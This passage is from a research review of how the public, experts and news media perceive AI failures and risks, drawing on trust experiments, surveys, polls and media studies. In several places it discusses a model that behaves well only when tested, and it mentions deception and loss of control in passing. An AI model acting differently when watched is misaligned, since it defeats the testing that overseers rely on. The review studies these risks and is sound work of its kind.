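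ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old, and its score doesn't show what current models can do. People may well keep projecting human difficulty onto newer models, since projection is a habit of the observer. But it misleads them only to the extent that human difficulty is still a poor guide to where models fail, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on these problems with a current model.

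### From one task to another

The maths experiment covered only one subject. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how far people generalise across subjects. Each respondent estimated the chance that a language model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law to logic puzzles.

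For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, has little effect on what people expect of a model's arithmetic. When the questions seemed related, errors counted for more than successes. A statistical model trained on the survey predicted a change of belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour would barely affect expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would. This is the easy-task inference again, although Vafa and colleagues warn that their reading of individual examples doesn't hold universally.

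Vafa and colleagues also checked whether people's expectations matched what eight models could do. If *b* is a person's estimate that an answer will be right, the score for that answer is *b* when it is right and α(1 − *b*) when it is wrong, where a larger α gives mistakes more weight. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1. For someone willing to rely on a model at 50% confidence, GPT-4 had the best score (0.57). For someone who demanded 99% confidence, it had the worst (0.379), slightly behind a much smaller model called Alpaca (0.392). They conclude that larger models can create false confidence, because a few good answers lead people to trust them on questions they can't answer. The differences at 99% confidence are small, the beliefs are estimates from a statistical model, and the language models date from 2023 and early 2024. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about today's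 models, but the mechanism behind false confidence doesn't depend on the ranking.

People seem to start out expecting an AI's ability to be fairly uniform across topics. In January 2023, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues had 203 people answer sets of 12 trivia questions and estimate how another person or an AI had done on the same set (*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, 2023). Without feedback, participants expected the AI to beat them by 3.0 questions and another person to beat them by 0.8. They also expected the AI's performance to vary less between topics such as video games and the history of art. When participants received feedback, they adjusted their estimates within four to six sets, but even after 16 sets they rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 questions above a person with similar scores.

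More recent work suggests that people carry over some of what they learn about a system from one task to the next, but learn slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, with a different fixed accuracy for each. People whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule requires.

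This caution partly offsets projection. If the observer in the worked example revised their estimate only half as much, one failure would lower it from 50% to about 28% instead of to 6%. That is still below the correct 43%, but the error is much smaller.

### When easy errors mattered no more than hard ones

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of whether silly errors put people off. The researchers told 577 US adults about a tool that draws diagrams from text prompts. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. Half the participants saw it fail on the simplest diagrams, and the other half saw it fail on the most complex. Participants then bid real money to use the tool themselves, earning 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram, so a higher bid meant more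 confidence that the tool would work.

| Hypothesis, registered in advance | Result |
|---|---|
| More errors reduce use | Supported: average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five errors |
| Easy errors reduce use more than hard ones | Not supported: 23 cents after easy errors, 25 after hard ones |
| That gap is wider when there are several errors | Not supported |
| Three easy errors reduce use at least as much as five hard ones, allowing a margin of five cents | Supported |
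| One easy error reduces use at least as much as three hard ones, with the same margin | Narrowly not supported |

The fourth result is weaker than it looks because two extra errors lowered bids by only two or three cents. With a five-cent margin, the hypothesis could pass even if the difficulty of the failed tasks made no difference. Overall, people responded to how many errors they saw but hardly at all to how silly the errors were.

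Easy errors did lower participants' opinion of AI's usefulness slightly more than hard errors, as measured by questionnaires before and after the task. As with the videos about language models, beliefs changed more than behaviour. People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI were an exception, as they bid less after five errors if those errors had been on easy diagrams. This was an exploratory subgroup analysis, so the result could be a fluke, but the group matters here because it has the least other information about AI.

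Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may tolerate an unhuman pattern of errors if they can recognize the pattern. People accept calculators, for example, even though they are superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation. In the experiment, the errors all fell at one end of the difficulty scale, which made the pattern fairly easy to learn. A chatbot's errors are more scattered, so the null result may not apply to chatbots.

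### Expecting an AI to choose as you would

Many of the decisions people hand to AI, such as how much risk to take with their money, have no correct answer. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a related mistake about such decisions. In January 2025, 300 people made choices in nine economic problems and then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. The chatbot's choices came from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

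| Problem | People's average choice | Their prediction for the AI | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

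In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also projected their own preferences onto the AI. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average predicted that the AI would give about 3.5 more. People's generosity also predicted their forecasts for a giving problem they had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating an earlier answer.

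Frequent users of generative AI projected about as much as everybody else, and their predictions were no more accurate. A second group of 300 people predicted other humans' choices. They projected to a similar degree but were much more accurate, so assuming that others are like oneself works reasonably well when the others are human.

GPT-4o is no longer a current model, and newer ones may choose more as people expect. He and colleagues think self-projection is the more durable finding, because people with different preferences can't all be right about what the same model will do. The implication for failures differs from that of the maths experiments. A person who assumes that an AI would choose as they would has little reason to check, and a choice that departs from their wishes may not look like an error.

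### When one system's failure counts against others

Several studies suggest that one system's failure can also lower people's opinions of unrelated systems. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and others in which people used several unrelated algorithms for prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed poorly, people became less willing to use the others.

In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) tested whether an assistant's misconduct affects opinions of others like it. Participants read about an office assistant, either a human or a chatbot, who deliberately installed malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind or installed ordinary software to get the job done. In the first study, with 720 people, the misconduct made participants think worse of the assistant and of similar assistants in general, and the effect on the group was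 about the same for humans and chatbots. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and participants judged humans or AIs in general. This time, the misconduct affected opinions of the group only when the assistant was an AI.

This asymmetry is less surprising than the title suggests, because people have met thousands of humans but most know only a few AI systems. One more bad human should hardly change their opinion of the species. Participants in the second study also judged the named AI less harshly as an individual than they judged the human. But Manoli and colleagues describe similar results from Longoni and others for ordinary mistakes. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, an AI's wrong decision about government welfare counted against other AIs more than a human official's counted against other humans.

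Some spillover of distrust is justified, because companies build chatbots by similar methods and many products run on the same few models, so a failure in one is some evidence about the rest. People are mistaken when they extend that distrust to systems that share little more than the label "AI". All of these studies measured opinions soon after a made-up or staged failure, so they can't show how long the distrust lasts.

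### Algorithms that people predict well

People can sometimes predict a system's behavior well. In the feed-ranking experiment by Popowski and colleagues, participants predicted correctly 85% of the time for algorithms that tracked a single concept as they understood it, and 54% of the time for the rest. Accuracy was about 80% for the least predictable algorithm in the first group and 62% for the most predictable in the second. Some participants did well with the wrong explanation. For example, they credited views or retweets when the algorithm counted only likes, and their predictions were often right because the three tend to rise together.

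*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites similar evidence that people can often predict when and how an AI will misclassify an image, though some mistakes baffle them.

These results are less reassuring about chatbots. Popowski and colleagues gave participants practice questions and told them whether each answer was right, and every algorithm had one fixed job. A chatbot does thousands of jobs, its failures don't fit any single concept, and users often don't learn that an answer was wrong. A chatbot feature with a narrow purpose, such as a filter for insults, is probably closer to the algorithms in the study.

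### Two consequences for priorities

These experiments measured predictions, trust, bids and choices, not which failures people think companies or governments should fix first. Any conclusion about priorities is therefore an inference, though a fairly natural one.

Silly errors can therefore draw more concern than they deserve. A miscounted letter is good evidence that a model miscounts letters, but it may be weak evidence about the model's medical advice. Someone who takes it as a sign of general incompetence will want it fixed urgently and may dismiss warnings about the model's capabilities. The parenting experiment supports this fairly directly, but the diagram experiment counts against it, at least where the pattern of errors is easy to see. Concern about a silly error can also be proportionate. If a pharmacy uses a model to copy dosages, a copying error is serious however easy the task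 is.

A system that has stopped making silly errors can also seem safe. Suppose the system in the worked example answers ten easy questions correctly. Using the rates borrowed from people, the observer's confidence that it can do the hard task rises from 50% to 97%, but with the true rates it should rise only to about 65%, treating the ten answers as independent. The maths experiment suggests that solving problems humans find hard would raise this confidence further, since people gave extra credit for it.

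Greater confidence can reduce checking. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) model a worker who divides limited effort between checking each project and taking on more of them. If the worker overestimates the AI, a more capable AI can lower total performance over some range, because the worker withdraws more effort than the improvement justifies. They find no such reversal when the worker judges the AI accurately. A model by He and colleagues gives a similar result for delegation, in which people who overestimate how closely an AI matches human preferences can end up worse off when the match improves. Both results are mathematical, and nobody has yet tested them in a workplace.

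The problem is worst for failures unrelated to performance on easy questions. A model that behaves well only when tested could answer everyday questions just as accurately as one that always behaves well. In the worked example, *a* and *u* would then be equal, and the observer's estimate should stay at 50% no matter how many correct answers they see.

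## Which failures the public notices and which experts rank highest

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) examines which failures people have in mind when they worry about a chatbot, something that measuring trust doesn't reveal. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 960 people in the United States in August 2025. They wrote 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso, many based on reported incidents, with two for each of 12 failure modes, such as hallucination, biased data and malicious use. Eight specialists in responsible AI checked how well the scenarios matched the failure modes.

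Each participant received one scenario at random, in one of two versions. About half read only the situation, such as asking Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy, and then described something that could go wrong. The rest also read what did go wrong (Waso suggested a recipe containing a cereal with nuts) and rated how likely something similar was to happen in real life. The first version matters most here because it shows which failures people think of before they are given an example.

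### What people name unprompted

The most common answers about what could go wrong were poor or unsatisfactory output, such as text that sounds robotic (27.8% of responses), and hallucination (26.7%). Only one scenario in 12 was written with hallucination in mind, so people brought it up far more often than the mix of scenarios would suggest.

Participants rarely mentioned malicious use or problematic data collection, although both are common in publicly reported incidents. They also seldom mentioned developers being unclear about what a model can and can't do. Li and colleagues think people mostly notice failures in a chatbot's output and overlook those that originate in how companies build and release it. Non-users raised data collection more often than users did, and one of them called generative AI "built on the theft of intellectual properties and plagiarism". People who object to how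 companies gather data may avoid the product, so its users would be less concerned about the issue than the general public.

Participants rated failures that come from how people use AI as more likely than the failures they named first. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their assigned essays rated it very likely, whereas only one person gave that rating to Waso summarising an article as gibberish. This doesn't show that people consider malicious use the most likely failure, because this group includes cheating at school and lawyers who don't check their filings, as well as deliberate disinformation. Most scenarios cast the participant as Waso's user, which probably made it less natural to imagine a user being at fault.

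Harms followed a different pattern from failures. When asked about AI's impact before seeing a scenario, about 13% of participants mentioned job losses, 12% the environment and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking, while 43% had only positive things to say. After seeing a scenario, they also named financial, legal and physical harms, so answers to a general question about AI understate people's ability to identify harms in a concrete situation. The harms they named depended much more on the situation than on the failure. For example, two scenarios illustrated the same failure of common sense, but participants associated the one about a trivia quiz with false beliefs and the one about a nut allergy with bodily injury. Participants also tended to name the same harms whether or not they had been told what went wrong.

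The sample was unusually experienced with generative AI. About 93% used it, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew survey that Li and colleagues cite. More than half of the users considered themselves proficient. A less experienced group might name hallucination less often, since many respondents seem to have named it because they had seen it.

The survey is also weak evidence about the least visible failures. None of its 12 failure modes covers a model that behaves well only when someone is testing it. Participants could have raised this failure themselves, but few people would think of it during an everyday task such as planning a dinner. The researchers added categories for unexpected answers such as over-reliance, but none for hidden misbehaviour.

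### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

The best recent evidence on expert priorities comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study run in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 272 experts from 37 countries who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. In a Delphi study, experts give ratings and reasons, see everyone else's answers without names, and may then revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, and repeated rounds can resolve disagreements caused by a misread definition.

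The experts judged how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030 if governments and companies took no further AI-specific precautions. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five severity levels, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion or the worldwide collapse of democracy. An expert who put 20 points on level 5, 30 each on levels 4 and 3, and 20 on level 2 would give the risk an expected severity of 3.5. In a separate question, each expert picked the three risks that concerned them most.

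| Five most severe risks | Mean severity | Estimated chance of catastrophe | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or skill at cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.5% | 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 26.8% |
| Competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads to unsafe releases | 3.49 | 16.6% | Not in the top five |
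| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 23.5% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Not in the top five |

The other two leading concerns were disinformation and influence campaigns (22.1%) and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6%).

The experts did not agree on what mattered most. Just over a quarter of them included the leading risk among their three concerns, about twice the 12.5% expected if they had picked at random. Saeri and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment (an AI system pursuing goals that its developers did not intend).

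The experts' concerns also differed from their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Competitive dynamics tied for first in severity but were not among the top five concerns. One possible reason is that experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, but chose concerns from the full list. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk's severity. A vivid risk outside an expert's field may have seemed more pressing to them than to a specialist. The experts may also have cared about harms that the severity scale didn't capture well.

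Experts take seriously the category closest to hallucination, the failure that non-experts name most readily. That category, false information, came fifth of 24, only 0.05 points below the top score. However, it covers much more than chatbot errors, and the experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe than the other four in the top five.

These experts specialise in AI risk, and many volunteered, so they may be more worried than AI experts in general. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. A loss of $100 billion is a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than a million deaths, so some of the percentages sound more alarming than they are.

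### What national polls show

Americans have become much more negative about AI overall. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five national polls that recruited respondents at random, and all five found more negative views than positive. In Pew's June 2026 poll, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle option. The ratio of concern to excitement has risen from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one.

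The public also worries about outcomes that nobody has seen. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 38% of US adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents, which may have raised those numbers. When asked to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Hardly anyone in the Carnegie Mellon survey brought up malicious use, but a majority chose it when Quinnipiac offered it as an option.

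Other polls from the autumn of 2026 found a similar mix of everyday and long-term worries. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covered a poll by the research centre AP-NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten respondents to that poll wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about science but worried about jobs.

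Wording affects these results a lot. In Pew's poll, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a seven-point gap. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a 24-point gap, with 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious. Differences between the samples may explain some of the discrepancy, but being more concerned than excited is also a different threshold from considering the risks very serious.

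Most of these questions let respondents say they are concerned about every risk. The 73% figure shows that people worry about extinction when a pollster mentions it, but not that they would rank it above job losses or false information. Quinnipiac's question is more informative about priorities because respondents had to choose between human misuse and autonomous agents.

### The same questions for experts and the public

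*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports Pew surveys in which 5,410 US adults and 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences answered the same questions. Differences in what the two groups were asked therefore can't explain differences in their answers. The surveys date from 2024, so the levels of opinion are out of date, but the comparison remains useful.

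| View | US adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Highly concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| More concerned than excited about AI overall | 51% | 15% |

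Experts and the public agreed about inaccurate information and bias, which are failures of the systems themselves. They disagreed most about how AI will affect people's working and social lives. Slightly more experts than non-experts were highly concerned about inaccurate information, which is evidence against the idea that non-experts worry about it because they know less.

The experts in this survey also seem much less worried than those in the Delphi study. Only 15% were more concerned than excited, whereas the Delphi panel gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The two studies used different questions and were a year apart, but their results probably differ mainly because one recruited people who work on AI and the other recruited people who work on its risks. Findings about expert opinion depend heavily on which experts researchers recruit.

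Researchers have found a similar gap outside the United States. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to each rate 15 brief descriptions of possible AI developments, drawn from a pool of 71. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging whether a development was good overall. The two groups largely agreed about medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but disagreed about letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions.

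### Dread, unfamiliarity and what experts leave out

Psychologists had studied gaps like this for decades before chatbots existed. The standard account is Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987). In one comparison it describes, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th, while the League members ranked them 22nd.

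The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. Non-experts could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk depended more on other characteristics of the hazard. Slovic and his colleagues had people rate hazards on many characteristics and found that two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, explained most of the variation. Dread is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic or fatal, or that seem to spread risks and benefits unfairly. Unfamiliarity is high for hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their effects. Dread was more strongly related than unfamiliarity to how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted it regulated.

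A wrong answer from a chatbot scores low on both factors because it is familiar, rarely fatal and easy to avoid by checking or by not using the chatbot, while an AI system that escapes human control scores high on both. Slovic's account therefore predicts that people will worry a great deal about a risk they can't see, provided they have heard of it. The Quinnipiac result fits this prediction, which suggests that public concern extends beyond visible errors.

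Slovic's account fits the concern about inaccurate information less well. In the Pew survey, two thirds of US adults were highly concerned about it, even though it evokes little dread. Experience with chatbots probably explains some of this concern, as Li and colleagues suggest it does for the answers in their survey.

*Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* (2015) adds that people often underestimate hazards that are familiar and inspire little dread. If this applies to AI, the public is most likely to overlook undramatic risks that build up during ordinary use, such as overreliance or a chatbot that agrees with its user too readily. Catastrophes that sound like science fiction would get more attention.

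Slovic also disputed the claim that the public is irrational about risk. He accepted that non-experts sometimes lack information about a hazard, but argued that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' because it includes legitimate considerations that a count of expected deaths leaves out. For example, a sport that participants choose might kill as many people as pollution from a factory whose profits go elsewhere. Treating these as equal risks is itself a value judgement, and people who object that the factory's neighbours never agreed to the pollution have not made a mistake about the numbers.

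The reply applies directly to disputes about AI training data. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 76 people who develop or research AI and 212 members of the public. Among the public, 90% opposed letting companies train models on copyrighted material without the owners' explicit consent and 4% supported it, compared with 64% and 31% of the practitioners. Technical knowledge can't settle whether a company should need consent. Loakman and Lin point out that practitioners may also have a conflict of interest, since easier access to data can help their careers. They recruited partly through university mailing lists and Reddit, so the percentages don't represent either group as a whole.

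The reply is weaker against the Delphi panel. Most AI risks have no yearly death counts, so the panel's numbers are judgements too. Its severity scale also included civil rights, privacy, democratic norms and unequal treatment, and the experts ranked concentration of power near the top. Experts on AI risk already consider much of what Slovic accused technical experts of omitting. But their scale measured how bad an outcome would be, and didn't separately measure whether the people affected had agreed to the risk.

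### Ignorance, values or different questions

If ignorance caused the gap, the gap should shrink as people learn more, but the evidence is mixed. Brauner and colleagues cite one study in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw AI as more risky, and others in which technical competence was associated with greater trust. If ignorance is the main cause, it is also hard to explain why Pew's two groups agree on inaccurate information and bias.

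Some public beliefs about AI seem to reflect ignorance of particular facts. In the Pew survey, 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public. One participant in the Carnegie Mellon survey described AI as "non biased and fact based". Missing knowledge could also explain why few people in that survey mentioned data collection, since nothing on the screen shows where a model's training text came from.

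Different values and different forecasts are hard to separate. The share highly concerned about job loss was 31 points lower among the experts than among the public (25% against 56%), but the experts were also much less likely to expect it. The public's 56% was seven eighths of the 64% who expected fewer jobs. If the same ratio held for the experts, about 34% of them would be highly concerned. Different forecasts would then account for about 22 of the 31 points, leaving nine for values, personal circumstances or anything else. This calculation is rough because it treats concern as proportional to expectation, but it suggests that much of the disagreement about jobs is over what will happen.

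Personal circumstances probably matter as well. Three quarters of Pew's experts thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. Experts also disagreed with one another in ways that technical knowledge doesn't obviously explain. Of the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Among all the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. *Laypeople and Experts risk perception of Cloud Computing Services* warns more generally that differences between experts and the public may come from factors other than expertise.

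The contrast between hallucinations and cyberweapons comes mostly from the different questions the two studies asked. Li and colleagues asked people to think of something that could go wrong while using a chatbot for an everyday task. Saeri and colleagues gave experts a list of 24 defined risks and asked about harm to the world over five years. An expert asked about an everyday task would presumably mention wrong answers too, and a member of the public who saw the list might well choose weapons. Neither study put its questions to the other group, so we don't know how large the gap would be if both groups answered the same questions.

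Most of the apparent contradictions in the evidence on non-experts come from the difference between unprompted answers and answers to direct questions. Non-experts rarely mention malicious use, data collection or human extinction unprompted. When surveys ask directly, large majorities express concern about data collection and extinction, and about half choose human misuse as their greater worry. Unprompted answers are probably the better guide to what people will notice, complain about or report, while direct questions are more useful for predicting which policies they would support.

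People can support a safety policy and still overlook a risk that is harder to recognize. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of adults supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development. Few of them are likely to ask whether a model that passes the tests for such a standard would behave the same way afterwards.

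## How news coverage selects and frames AI failures

Few people would work out for themselves that a model might behave differently when it is being tested, so those who know about this risk probably learned of it from the news. Reporters and editors choose which failures to cover and how to frame them. When a lawyer files citations that a chatbot made up, the story can be about a careless lawyer, an unreliable product or a chatbot that lies.

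Selection is harder to study than framing. The main content analyses count how often risks appear in the news, but have no independent list of failures to compare those counts with. They can show that one risk gets more coverage than another, but not whether the extra coverage is warranted.

### Coverage in six countries

For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language online news from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to find 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into seven risk categories. An article could fall into more than one. The table gives the share of each country's articles that covered four of these categories.

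| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37.3% | 36.8% | 28.9% | 34.5% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Malicious use | 31.1% | 38.0% | 34.5% | 38.6% | 34.9% | 32.5% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20.2% | 21.2% | 15.5% | 20.5% | 25.9% | 24.2% |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 16.4% | 21.9% | 15.4% | 18.9% |

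System safety, which covers both unreliable systems and dangerous capabilities, reached 21.4% in Israel and 20.0% in the United States and was lower elsewhere. Human-computer interaction, which covers overreliance, unsafe use and loss of human agency, received the least coverage, at 9.3% of all articles, and privacy received the second least.

About a third of the articles covered malicious use, though ordinary users rarely see it and participants in the Carnegie Mellon survey seldom named it unprompted. Misinformation, the category that includes hallucinations and political falsehoods, got much less coverage than malicious use in every country. These figures don't fit a simple account in which reporters focus on visible errors. The low coverage of overreliance fits better with the claim that people overlook undramatic risks that build up during ordinary use. That low coverage may also be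 reasonable, since the Delphi panel gave overreliance one of its lower severity ratings.

GPT-4o's categories matched the researchers' own labels well on a sample of 300 effects, with an average score of 0.90 out of 1, but only 0.76 for human-computer interaction. Missing articles are a bigger problem. The researchers could retrieve only 31,252 of the 178,172 articles they had identified, because the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls and sign-up pages. The results therefore describe free online news better than they describe the press as a whole.

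### The same category, told from left and right

Allaham and colleagues also compared US outlets by political leaning, using ratings from the website Media Bias Fact Check. Right-leaning outlets covered malicious use in 43% of their articles, compared with 36% for left-leaning outlets. They also covered discrimination more often (36% against 25%). Left-leaning outlets covered socioeconomic and environmental harm more often (37% against 26%). Both groups covered misinformation almost equally often.

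Right-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination than left-leaning ones, but the two groups covered different victims, which a count of articles would not show. Right-leaning outlets reported on Google's Gemini depicting America's founding fathers as people of colour, and on chatbots that supposedly favoured the left. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that discriminated against applicants of colour, and on a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial-recognition error.

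Left- and right-leaning outlets covered system safety differently, which matters more for risks that non-experts find harder to recognize. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak capabilities and guardrails that users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on human extinction and loss of control. The researchers chose the examples behind this contrast, and only about 460 of the 7,893 US articles came from right-leaning outlets. Still, the contrast suggests that whether readers hear about visible faults or catastrophe may depend partly on which outlets they read.

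### Caution in elite newspapers

Studies that use newspaper archives are less affected by paywalls, and they mostly find that coverage in elite newspapers is cautious. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Most contained neither grand promises nor complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier ones, and the complaints were more common than the promises. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. About 90% were mainly about the present.

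The most commonly mentioned drawback, in 53% of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. Bias and inequality appeared in 25%, and unforeseen or runaway risks in 9%. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses. The coverage was sober in tone and favoured shortcomings people could already observe. This gives some support to the idea that visible failures get priority, but reporters in early 2022 had much less reason to write about dangerous capabilities than they do now.

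The tone of coverage varied with who was quoted. When everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when nobody quoted had one. Grand promises tended to come from people developing the product. This doesn't prove that the choice of source determined the tone, because a reporter covering a product launch will naturally call the company, while one investigating a failure will call someone else. But it does show one way failures can drop out of a story. Coverage was most critical when activists appeared, but they appeared in only eight articles.

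Vicsek and colleagues' sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release. Evidence from after the release is thinner but points in a similar direction. The University of Manchester press release *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. The study found more nuance and criticism than earlier accounts had assumed. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of that year's coverage, concludes that established US media have moved beyond their early optimism. The fears it identifies range from disinformation and biased algorithms to existential risk.

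British coverage of generative AI was more excited, but also worried. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, examined 240 UK articles from March to December 2023. Words presenting the technology as revolutionary appeared in 63.8% of them. The articles discussed concerns much more than benefits, and the two main concerns were misinformation and the threat to human existence. In the American sample of 2021–22, only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity. The two studies covered different countries and types of outlet, so comparing them can't measure how far coverage changed, but by 2023 the news was clearly covering a hypothetical catastrophe.

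Elite newspapers also seem to place responsibility more broadly than their readers might. Lee and Park (2026) found in *Framing Generative AI* that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* attributed responsibility for ethical problems with generative AI to society more often than to individuals. Americans, by contrast, often see technology as objective and blame harm on whoever misused it, according to interviews by the FrameWorks Institute, a US nonprofit that tests messages for advocacy groups.

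### From research paper to headline

Some of the framing is in the grammar. "The model fooled its testers" suggests a culprit in a way that "the test missed the error" does not. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, developed a way to measure this kind of language automatically. They remove the word for the technology from a sentence, leaving a gap, and have a language model estimate which pronouns would fit there. The score is

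A = ln(probability of a human pronoun, such as "she" / probability of a non-human one, such as "it").

A score of 0 means that a human pronoun and "it" are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. In a random sample of sentences about software, the average score was −3.28, so "it" was about 27 times as likely as a human pronoun in a typical sentence.

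Cheng and colleagues scored how much 601,964 abstracts of computing and statistics papers, and 13,719 news headlines and opening lines that cited such papers, humanized the technology. The news text scored higher than the abstracts, even when compared only with the papers it cited, so the gap wasn't just due to reporters choosing papers with more humanizing language. Verbs that distinguished the highest-scoring news sentences included "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool". Part of the gap may be due to genre, since abstracts are full of phrases such as "we propose a model", in which the technology doesn't perform the action.

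Researchers share the blame for humanizing language, which increased in abstracts over the 15 years studied but showed no significant increase in headlines. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) extends the measurement to December 2024, when 48% of abstracts about large language models had at least one sentence that leaned towards a human reading, up from just over 40% in January 2023. Journalists who repeat a researcher's wording may humanize a model without meaning to.

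News language that likens AI to a person is not always flattering. Notes on *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* describe uses that range from repeating companies' own stories to calling chatbots "bullshitters". In Graves-Sandriman's UK sample, only 14.6% of articles used words that likened generative AI to a person, far fewer than called it revolutionary.

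### What frames do to readers

Content analysis can't show whether readers adopt a frame. Graves-Sandriman cites research in which people's opinions of a technology often matched the way news stories framed it. But Vicsek and colleagues stress that audiences rarely accept a frame completely, and that education, values and experience affect how they respond.

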